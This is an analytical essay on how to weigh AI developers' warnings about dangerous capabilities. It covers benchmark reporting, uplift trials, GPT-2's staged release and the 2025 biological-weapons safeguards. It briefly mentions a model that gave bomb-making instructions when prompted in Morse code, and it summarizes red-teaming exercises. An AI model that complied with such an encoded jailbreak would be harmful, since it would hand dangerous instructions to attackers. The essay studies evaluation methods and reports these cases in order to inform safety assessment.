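# Judging AI Developers' Warnings by the Evidence They Publish

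## What a developer's risk claim says and what could support it

Companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often warn the public that such models could cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or systems that people can no longer control. These warnings, here called risk claims, may be about one model or AI in general. Governments, journalists and customers have to decide how far to believe them, usually with much less information than the company has.

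The developer can run the model as often as it likes and holds the test results and records of customer use, while the public gets a summary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review prepared with help from more than 100 experts, lists some of the information that developers often keep private: the training data, safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets or the model's security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) adds that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. The developer is also selling the model, and may gain from making a danger look larger or smaller than it is.

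### Five statements in one warning

Take an invented case. A developer announces that its new model can break into the computers that control water treatment plants, and that anyone with a laptop could soon cut off a city's water. It adds that it has built strong protections, and that for now it will sell the model only to selected customers. The announcement contains five statements:

1. Ability: the model can break into the control computers of water plants.
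2. Access: people who could not do this before now can.
3. Harm: some of those people would do it, and whole cities would lose their water.
4. Safeguards: the developer's protections prevent a good part of that harm.
5. Response: selling only to selected customers is therefore the right course.

Suppose the developer accurately reports a test in which the model took over a simulated plant in three of ten attempts. That is good evidence of the ability, at least against a simulated plant. But the testers were engineers, so the test doesn't show whether a beginner could get the same result. It also doesn't show whether staff at a real plant would reopen the valves within the hour, how often the protected model refuses to help, or whether cities would be safer if the water companies got the model first.

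A striking result that checks out makes the developer look reliable, and readers may extend that trust to statements for which the developer offered nothing. Some arithmetic with made-up numbers shows how little they should. Say a reader is 95% sure of the ability, gives access a 50% chance if the ability is real, and gives the harm a 30% chance if access is real too. The whole forecast then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 14%. A perfect demonstration of the ability raises that to 15%. Evidence about beginners, or about how water plants recover, could move it much further in either direction. (A 15% chance of cities without water may be reason enough to act, which is a question about the response.)

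Sayash Kapoor and colleagues break down warnings in a similar way in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask six questions about any claim that freely downloadable models make misuse easier: what the threat is, how large the risk already was, what defences existed, what evidence shows an added risk, how easily defenders could adapt, and what the claim assumes.

### What a test of ability measures

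Developers support statements about a model's abilities mainly with tests called capability evaluations. One such test might consist of multiple-choice questions about virology. In a more realistic one, the model tries to break into a simulated company network, and evaluators count how many steps of the break-in it completes. A benchmark is a standard test that researchers reuse to compare models.

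The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget and repeated attempts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says testers should aim to match the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that nobody knows exactly how much effort that is.

A model's score can depend heavily on how many tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, it may use per attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, varied this limit for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They did the work for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. Raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million added about 12 percentage points on average on FrontierMath,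 a set of very hard mathematics problems. A far greater increase added almost nothing on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Extra tokens help a lot on hacking tasks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one model with 2.5 million tokens per task could handle hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes, and with 50 million it could handle tasks that take about four hours. If the score is still rising when testers stop raising the limit, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

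A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further, stating that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. High scores should be interpreted with the test's budget in mind. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets show what well-funded attackers could achieve, while results at small budgets show what people with few resources could. If the invented developer needed 50 million tokens and expert-built tools to take over its simulated plant, the result shows little about what someone with few resources could do.

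### How a headline score can flatter

A score means little without a baseline, a result the developer chooses to compare it with. The baseline may come from people working without AI, an older model, or an ordinary tool such as a program that scans for known flaws. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, collects examples from company announcements. Anthropic compared its Claude 3 Opus with scores that OpenAI had published for the first GPT-4 a year earlier. The newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan had results for both, though Chan, who had used all three models, still thought Opus was slightly better. OpenAI announced that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. It had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, but the rival scores it listed came from models without that prompting. Under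 equal conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

Developers can also select results before outsiders see any. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* describes a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. The study found that large companies tested many private variants and released only the best ones' scores.

Allowing repeated attempts can raise a model's score substantially. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) describes a standard called PASS@100, under which at least one right answer in 100 attempts counts as success. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts will pass that test 99.4% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994. Which figure matters depends on whether an attacker can recognise the attempt that worked and on the consequences of failed attempts. In the AISI experiments, letting models submit more than one answer added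 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, and 14.4 points on the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model learned after each attempt whether it was right, and 9.3 points when it did not.

The scaffold, the software around a model, can also affect its score. *SWE-Test* (2026) measures how well models find vulnerabilities, software flaws that an attacker could use. Kimi-K2.6 scored 16.7% in its developer's scaffold and 3.7% in a neutral one. A second model showed a similar gap, but two models are too few for a general rule.

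Not every published score is inflated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' results on benchmarks that leading developers report with the same models' results on other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant sign of gaming or selective reporting. A developer's choices can also lower the score when a test measures danger. Chan describes how OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. The company scored five stages of the plan separately, applied the stricter significance threshold meant for five unrelated questions, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages belonged to one task, and that the effect was significant when their scores were combined.

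### From ability to harm

Evidence about access comes from measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. For the water plant, testers could give 20 students the model and another 20 only a search engine and existing hacking tools. If 12 of the first group break in and 10 of the second, the model has added little, even though 12 break-ins may sound alarming. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the data may not show. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), developers' policies on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons mostly set a demanding standard. The people helped must be non-experts, the help must let them reliably produce and use a weapon, and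 the difference must be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Answering an expert's questions well does not meet any of these conditions.

Judging whether an ability could lead to harm requires a threat model, which describes who would act, with what resources, against whom, and how the ability would lead to the damage. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of a software developer who attacks an employer from inside. An AI's skill at scouting the network from outside hardly matters in this case because the attacker already knows the network, but its help in carrying out the attack matters a great deal. The threat model therefore determines which abilities are worth testing. It also makes it possible to estimate how much risk AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes scenarios such as ransomware against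 a small firm, estimates the risk with and without AI, and calls the difference the marginal risk.

Criminals may also ignore an ability that looks useful to them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give the example of phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models could write fluent phishing emails by the end of 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported cases in 2023, probably because writing the emails was never the hard part. Their verdict that chatbots posed only a moderate hacking risk applies to the models of early 2025 and is now out of date, but a developer's risk claim still needs separate evidence of skill, adoption and impact.

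### Safeguards and the choice of response

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its users or restricting who has access to it. To show that safeguards work, a developer needs test results with and without them, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for publishing both. If a developer tests only the protected model and it scores low, the model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but refuse in a way that a simple trick would get round. The Singapore Consensus mentions a system that gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release.

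When developers publish this evidence, most of it appears in a system card, the report that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The invented developer's card might give the three successes in ten attempts, the budget for each attempt and the share of harmful requests the model refused. A long card may still describe poor tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for documenting evaluations, warns that developers could pass off complete paperwork as proof of a rigorous test.

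The developer's response usually follows from a safety framework, a written policy that requires stricter safeguards when a model reaches stated levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. One rule might be that a model goes only to vetted customers if it can take over a simulated water plant unaided. Such a rule explains the developer's decision but doesn't show that it was right, because the threshold may be badly placed or the tests behind it too weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks on elicitation because it listed its techniques but did not relate them to the effort that real attackers would make. To defend a response, a developer has to compare it with alternatives such as a wider release, a delay, or early access for the people who run the plants. That comparison involves judging how much risk is acceptable, which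 no test of the model can settle.

### Kinds of support, from weakest to strongest

| Kind of support | In the water plant example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The developer says the model can break in | Everything except the developer's word |
| Selected example | A video of one successful break-in | How many attempts failed, and how much people helped |
| Full results with method | All ten attempts, with prompts, tools, budget and baseline | Whether the developer ran and reported the test faithfully |
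| Outside test with access | An independent evaluator tests the model with and without safeguards | Whether the evaluator could choose the tests and publish freely |
| Independent replication | A second team gets the same result on its own simulated plant | Whether real plants resemble the simulations |
| Observed outcome | Investigators trace a real break-in to the model | Whether the case is typical, and whether the attackers needed the model |

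The ranking applies to each statement separately. If a developer only asserts a forecast about cities losing water, that forecast is still just an assertion, even after ten replications of a hacking test. The steps in the ranking also overlap in practice, and a careful test by the developer can be stronger evidence than a hasty one by an outsider.

An independent evaluator is an organization outside the developer that tests models, such as AISI or the nonprofit METR. Its funding and its access to the model affect how much weight its results deserve. Brundage and colleagues sort outside checks into four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out such an audit. Good evaluators also state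 the limits of their tests. When AISI reported that Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had completed an attack on a simulated network, it added that its simulations were easier to attack than real systems.

Observed outcomes rank highest as evidence but arrive last. By the time investigators have traced a break-in, the warning is too late for the victims, and if a safeguard works, there may be no break-in to trace.

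### Doubting a claim and believing its opposite

A gap in the evidence is a reason to doubt a claim, but a much weaker reason to think it false. Kapoor and colleagues applied their six questions to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that those six studies might still be right, even though they did not show an increased risk on their own.

Critics who say that a model cannot do something owe the same kind of evidence as developers who say that it can. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined academic papers that test language models. Among the 12,668 papers whose models they could place on a common scale of ability, the typical paper had tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. Yet they estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A paper that tests a cheap, older model without tools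 and concludes that AI cannot diagnose patients goes beyond its evidence, as does a press release that exaggerates what a model can do.

A developer's silence should count against it less when publishing the information would have done more harm. The invented developer has a good reason to withhold the working method of its break-in, because criminals could copy it, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of failed attempts. If that number is missing, a reader may fairly give the claim less weight.

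## GPT-2 in 2019: a model withheld as too dangerous

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release the full version because people might misuse it. It released the full version nine months later, having found hardly any sign of misuse. Critics of later warnings cite the case as a false alarm, and journalists returned to it in 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its model Mythos. According to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?*, OpenAI had declared GPT-2 too dangerous to be released. The original announcement does not use those words and is much more tentative.

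### The claim and its wording

GPT-2 produced text by predicting one word after another. It could continue an opening sentence or two for a page in a similar style. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) included samples that the company said it had picked by hand. OpenAI wrote that about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on topics that appear often on the web. The model could do badly on technical topics, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

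OpenAI's announcement used the words "We can also imagine" to introduce four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild GPT-2, but said that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give others time to discuss what such systems might do.

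OpenAI supported its claim about GPT-2's ability far better than its claim about harm. It published a technical paper, benchmark results and a small version of the model that anyone could run. It withheld the training data, the training code and the larger versions, so outsiders could not test the model that the warning was about. For the claim about harm, it offered little beyond its list of possible misuses, and the nearest thing to a test of misuse was a version of GPT-2 that wrote product reviews. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later conceded in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that the team had not done enough experiments to support each claim of misuse, and gave impersonation as an example.

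### Release in four stages

OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2, from the smallest to the largest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the process, give the sizes and months below. The exact date of the last stage comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). (OpenAI's first posts put the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.)

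| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a model agreement for sharing with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

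From May, OpenAI also shared the two largest versions with selected partners. Four research organizations studied how readers judged the models' text, how extremists might use it, how well software could detect it, and what biases it contained.

### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that, in an early study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, while 83% judged real *New York Times* articles credible. A person had selected the samples, so the test fairly represents a propaganda office with staff to choose its texts, but not a spammer who posts thousands of texts unread.

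Their follow-up used stories that no one had hand-picked. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. Many readers could not follow their story's logic and some suspected fake news, but none said a machine had written it.

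OpenAI cited the small gap in credibility scores between the 774-million-parameter model (6.72) and the full model (6.91) as a reason to release the full model. That comparison covers only the last step, after the 774-million model was already public. A developer that releases models in small enough steps can nearly always show that the next one adds little. The full model's lead over the 355-million version was 0.84 points, more than four times the gap OpenAI cited. The study also covered only one news topic, and readers who find a story credible may still not change their minds or their votes.

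Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on four collections of extremist texts: right-wing, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models wrote passages that mostly kept to the vocabulary and positions of their sources. Someone with the texts and some programming skill could therefore build a propaganda generator, though the study didn't examine whether extremists wanted one or would have gained anything over writing the material themselves.

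GPT-2's text turned out to be hard to detect. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half of the samples were human-written. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written, it would flag 95 of those and 495 of the human ones, so about five flags in six would be wrong. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one detection method dropped to 76%.

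OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the announcement, so the warning may have given people the idea. They found no malicious code in circulation and concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. They also said that such monitoring could easily miss sophisticated criminals and states, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

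The studies established that GPT-2 could write passable propaganda, which propagandists could already write themselves. Nobody measured uplift, meaning how much cheaper or more plentiful the model would make their output, although Solaiman and colleagues named the time and expertise that a model saves as a key consideration.

### How quickly others rebuilt the model

The day after the announcement, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that a copy would cost about $50,000 in rented computing for a month of training, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

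Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a full-size model by June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the work took around 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, with Google donating most of the computing. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In August a group at Brown University published its own replica. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model with about $50,000 of computing, and that it performed similarly to GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. OpenAI said that month that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

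Withholding the full model therefore delayed public access to something like it by about six months, and the delay would have been shorter if Leahy had kept to his plan. Clark suspects that fewer people would have rebuilt GPT-2 if OpenAI had released it, because some of them wanted to prove the company wrong. The Brown students had to assemble their own training data, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading the dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

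### Publicity or a trial of caution

Many academic researchers in the field suspected a publicity stunt. Howard reported at the time that they argued the model was nothing special and OpenAI could only be keeping it secret to generate hype. OpenAI did seek attention. In an interview recorded on the day of the announcement, Clark compared OpenAI to a lawnmower maker that leads its press campaign by saying its mower leaks a little oil (80,000 Hours, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*). He explained that journalists felt the risks of AI got too little coverage, and that OpenAI was offering them a way to write about those risks. Both the first and the last announcement also invited readers to apply for jobs.

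Yet much of what OpenAI did is hard to explain as pure promotion. It pointed out the model's mistakes, admitted that others could copy it, and promised to revisit the decision after six months, which it did. It also gave outsiders access to the withheld versions and published results that both supported and weakened its warning. A laboratory can both worry sincerely about a model and enjoy the coverage. The evidence for the harm was thin whatever OpenAI's motive.

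The decision was easier to defend as a trial of caution, mainly because a delay of a few months had few drawbacks. But it gave the least protection against the people most able to do harm. Howard, who remained undecided, saw a benefit in giving people time to prepare. He also saw that the delay would hold back small groups that wanted to study the model or build defences, because they could not spend $100,000 on a copy, as a foreign government easily could. Solaiman and colleagues likewise expected staged release to affect mostly attackers with low or moderate skills, and their monitoring had found that the least skilled of these posed little danger.

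OpenAI also kept control over the outside research. Its standard agreement required partners to submit a manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher and to wait for the company's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers also co-wrote OpenAI's report. None of this shows that OpenAI suppressed a result, but readers have to trust that it didn't. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests letting a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors don't have to fear losing access over unflattering findings.

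### Why a quiet outcome does not settle the matter

A decision made under uncertainty has to be judged by what people could know when they made it. Suppose OpenAI had reason in February 2019 to see a 10% chance that immediate release would lead to serious abuse. Even if that estimate was exactly right, there was a 90% chance that no serious abuse would follow. Whether a delay was worthwhile depends on the chance of harm, its size, the share of it that a delay would prevent, and the drawbacks of waiting. If a delay would have prevented a fifth of the harm, its expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2% of the harm, and waiting is worthwhile if its drawbacks are smaller than that. The share prevented was probably the weakest number in OpenAI's case, since the model was so easy to rebuild.

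Anyone could download the Brown model from August, and OpenAI had seen no misuse by November, which is still some evidence that the model was not dangerous. If a dangerous model had an even chance of causing visible abuse in that time, seeing none would lower the 10% estimate to about 5%. The estimate would fall less if the most likely abusers were states, whose activity OpenAI could hardly observe. The preparations probably did not prevent abuse either, because the detectors were too unreliable.

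Five years later, Clark reviewed the original list and found that every misuse on it had occurred, but mostly with much better systems released long afterwards, and with milder effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use so far was one OpenAI had not foreseen, which was mass-producing low-grade text to earn money online. He attributed part of the error to the team having asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the model. Few attackers had OpenAI's skills, and large-scale misuse did not happen until there were tools that anyone could operate.

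### What carries over to stronger models

The GPT-2 case is good evidence that capable people at a lab can foresee how a model will be misused but badly misjudge how soon the misuse will come and how severe it will be. That is a reason to ask any developer for experiments supporting each harm it predicts. The case is much weaker evidence about what a later model can do, which testers can examine directly. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* makes this distinction, contrasting the 2019 warning with the thousands of software flaws that Anthropic said Mythos had found.

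Later models are not necessarily as easy to copy as GPT-2, either. In 2019 the engineer Chip Huyen, whom The Decoder quotes, doubted that staged release was useful for GPT-2 because others could replicate the work so easily, though she thought it might set a precedent. Copying GPT-2 later became even easier. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* describes one such effort, but it puts the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Withholding an expensive model can therefore keep it out of more hands for longer, provided that nobody leaks it. In 2022 the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion first offered it only through a hosted service, but the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

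## Biological weapons warnings in 2025 and the trials behind them

Six years after GPT-2, developers had much more elaborate tests for dangerous abilities, but the results were not always conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and carries out tasks, and treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Neither company said it had shown that the danger was real.

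### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets graded standards of protection. Anthropic's models before Opus 4 had all needed only the second level, ASL-2. The third, ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. When it announced the decision, Anthropic explained that the policy requires ASL-3 when a model reaches this threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it, as was the case with Opus 4.

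This rule requires a company to show that a model is safe. Suppose a company clears a model only if it is 95% sure that the model is below the threshold, and declares it dangerous only if it is 95% sure that the model is above. "Cannot rule out" then covers every probability of danger from 5% to 95%. A reader learns from the phrase that the tests were inconclusive, but very little about how likely the danger is. The phrase also becomes harder to avoid as models improve. Once every new model beats the experts on a set of questions, companies can no longer use those questions to clear any model, even one that might be useless to a real attacker.

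The statement commits Anthropic to act. For Opus 4, the company added filters that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. It also added monitoring, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. It reserved the right to relax these measures if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

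OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar choice. OpenAI rates a model's capability "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but it activated the safeguards for that level anyway. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough to cross it. When it assessed GPT-2, OpenAI had considered only the latest improvement.

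Fortune (2025) dropped the qualification when it wrote that OpenAI's rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. A label like "High capability" is easy to read that way. The rating also changes what the developer has to prove. If it can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability, its case for releasing the model depends on the safeguards.

### Question sets and expert red-teaming

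Both companies set their models exams, using versions with the safeguards removed where they could.

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 33 questions on biological weapons | Threshold: better than experts on 27 | Better on 17 |
| Anthropic: virology questions with images | Experts' average: 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
| Anthropic: two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
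| OpenAI: 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Human average: 40% | Above it, but no better than earlier models |
| OpenAI: 108 questions on faulty lab procedures | Median expert: 42% | Below it |
| OpenAI: questions on hands-on know-how | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; experts' consensus: 80% | Between the two |

The test results were mixed. On one of the long tasks, Opus 4 scored above the threshold at which Anthropic considers the ability present. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, though Anthropic noted in the system card that human grading made those scores unreliable. ChatGPT agent beat most experts on one set of questions about laboratory work but scored below the median expert on another.

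In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from a model. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days red-teaming Claude and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. OpenAI had seven experts spend three to five hours each with ChatGPT agent. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills and good judgement, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

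SecureBio, a nonprofit that designs biosecurity tests, also examined ChatGPT agent. On ten questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But the agent's behaviour seemed to change during testing. It began answering after a single short burst of reasoning, and it scored below o3 on two other question sets. Those low scores probably reflect a fault in the session more than the model's limits.

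Expert judgements like these are useful for finding out which steps a model helps with, but they are still the opinions of small groups, chosen by the developer, about what an imagined attacker could do.

### The uplift trial behind the Opus 4 decision

Anthropic also ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 participants, recruited through two outside firms, had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans on a detailed scale covering the key steps.

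The control group averaged 25% ± 13 points. The group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13, and a group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11. Anthropic divided both scores by the control group's to get an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

Anthropic had concluded that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out concern. This was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the ± 13 describes the spread among participants and each group had nine people, a rough 95% range for the uplift is 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. If it describes the uncertainty of the averages, the range is wider. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*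 compares uplift studies and lists only descriptive ratios for this trial, with no statistical test.

Even perfect plans could not have reached the upper line, since five times 25% is 125%. Anthropic's alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible if it means a gap of 80 percentage points, because the largest possible gap was 75. The trial could therefore have ruled out the danger or left the question open, but it could not have established the danger. Yet Anthropic describes uplift trials as the usual way to establish that a model has crossed a threshold.

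A written plan also leaves out most of the work. Anthropic called such trials much weaker stand-ins for real situations, which also depend on practical skill, access to materials and persistence. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model one small step on a long pathway with technical, operational and motivational barriers. She adds that the risk across the whole pathway is very hard to test.

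Trials of this kind do not measure how many people would attempt a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who worries that a large number of malicious but otherwise average people might kill millions if it became easy. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, replies in the same article that most people do not want to commit terrorism, and that those who do rarely have the expertise. Both think AI could increase the risk by giving skill to people who already have the motive, but they disagree about how many such people there are.

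### Two larger trials published in 2026

Two studies released in February 2026 tested models from mid-2025, including Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), led by the data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores.

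The other study took place in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants had eight weeks to complete five tasks, such as keeping cells alive, that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the models ran without their safety filters. The nonprofit Active Site carried out the trial. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers. The team consulted the Forum on the design, but the Forum had no authority over it.

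Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have made its rate the higher one. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At rates as low as those observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI had no effect.

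The detailed results slightly favour the AI group. In the cell task, 68.8% of its members succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers afterwards added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated the uplift for a typical task at a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The result is evidence against very large uplift for novices from the models behind the 2025 warnings. It does not refute Anthropic's statement that it could not rule the danger out, since a range of 0.74 to 2.62 allows for anything from a hindrance to more than a doubling. Specialists and people with strong forecasting records had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. One of the trial's authors reports in a post for METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of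 the current risk somewhat. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that even a fivefold uplift in a future trial would come with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Results like these go out of date quickly. Developers released four new leading models during the trial, and Anthropic was selling Opus 4.6 by the time the results were published. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict anything. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but its author considers the shortage of people who can run such studies a bigger obstacle than money.

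### Why written and laboratory results differ

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. A written plan earns partial credit, while one fatal mistake can ruin months of laboratory work. If a project has ten steps and a person with the model gets each one right 63% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. For someone who gets each step right 25% of the time, it is about one in a million. The average score is 2.5 times higher with the model and the chance of success is about ten thousand times higher, but the attacker still nearly always fails. An uplift ratio based on partial credit can therefore understate how much the model helps or overstate how likely an attack is to succeed, so a developer should also report how many plans would have worked.

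Novices also get less help from a model than it could give. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares scores on SecureBio's virology test. Experts averaged 22%, novices with AI help 28%, and the latest models working alone 55% to 61%. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may discard a right answer for a wrong one. In the laboratory trial, four in ten participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. But participants who used the models more did no better in the cell task, so more practice with the models might not have helped.

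The models also made mistakes that beginners could not spot. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials in one of the harder tasks. SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, they found that wrong advice was frequent, so it held participants back along with their lack of hands-on skill. Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

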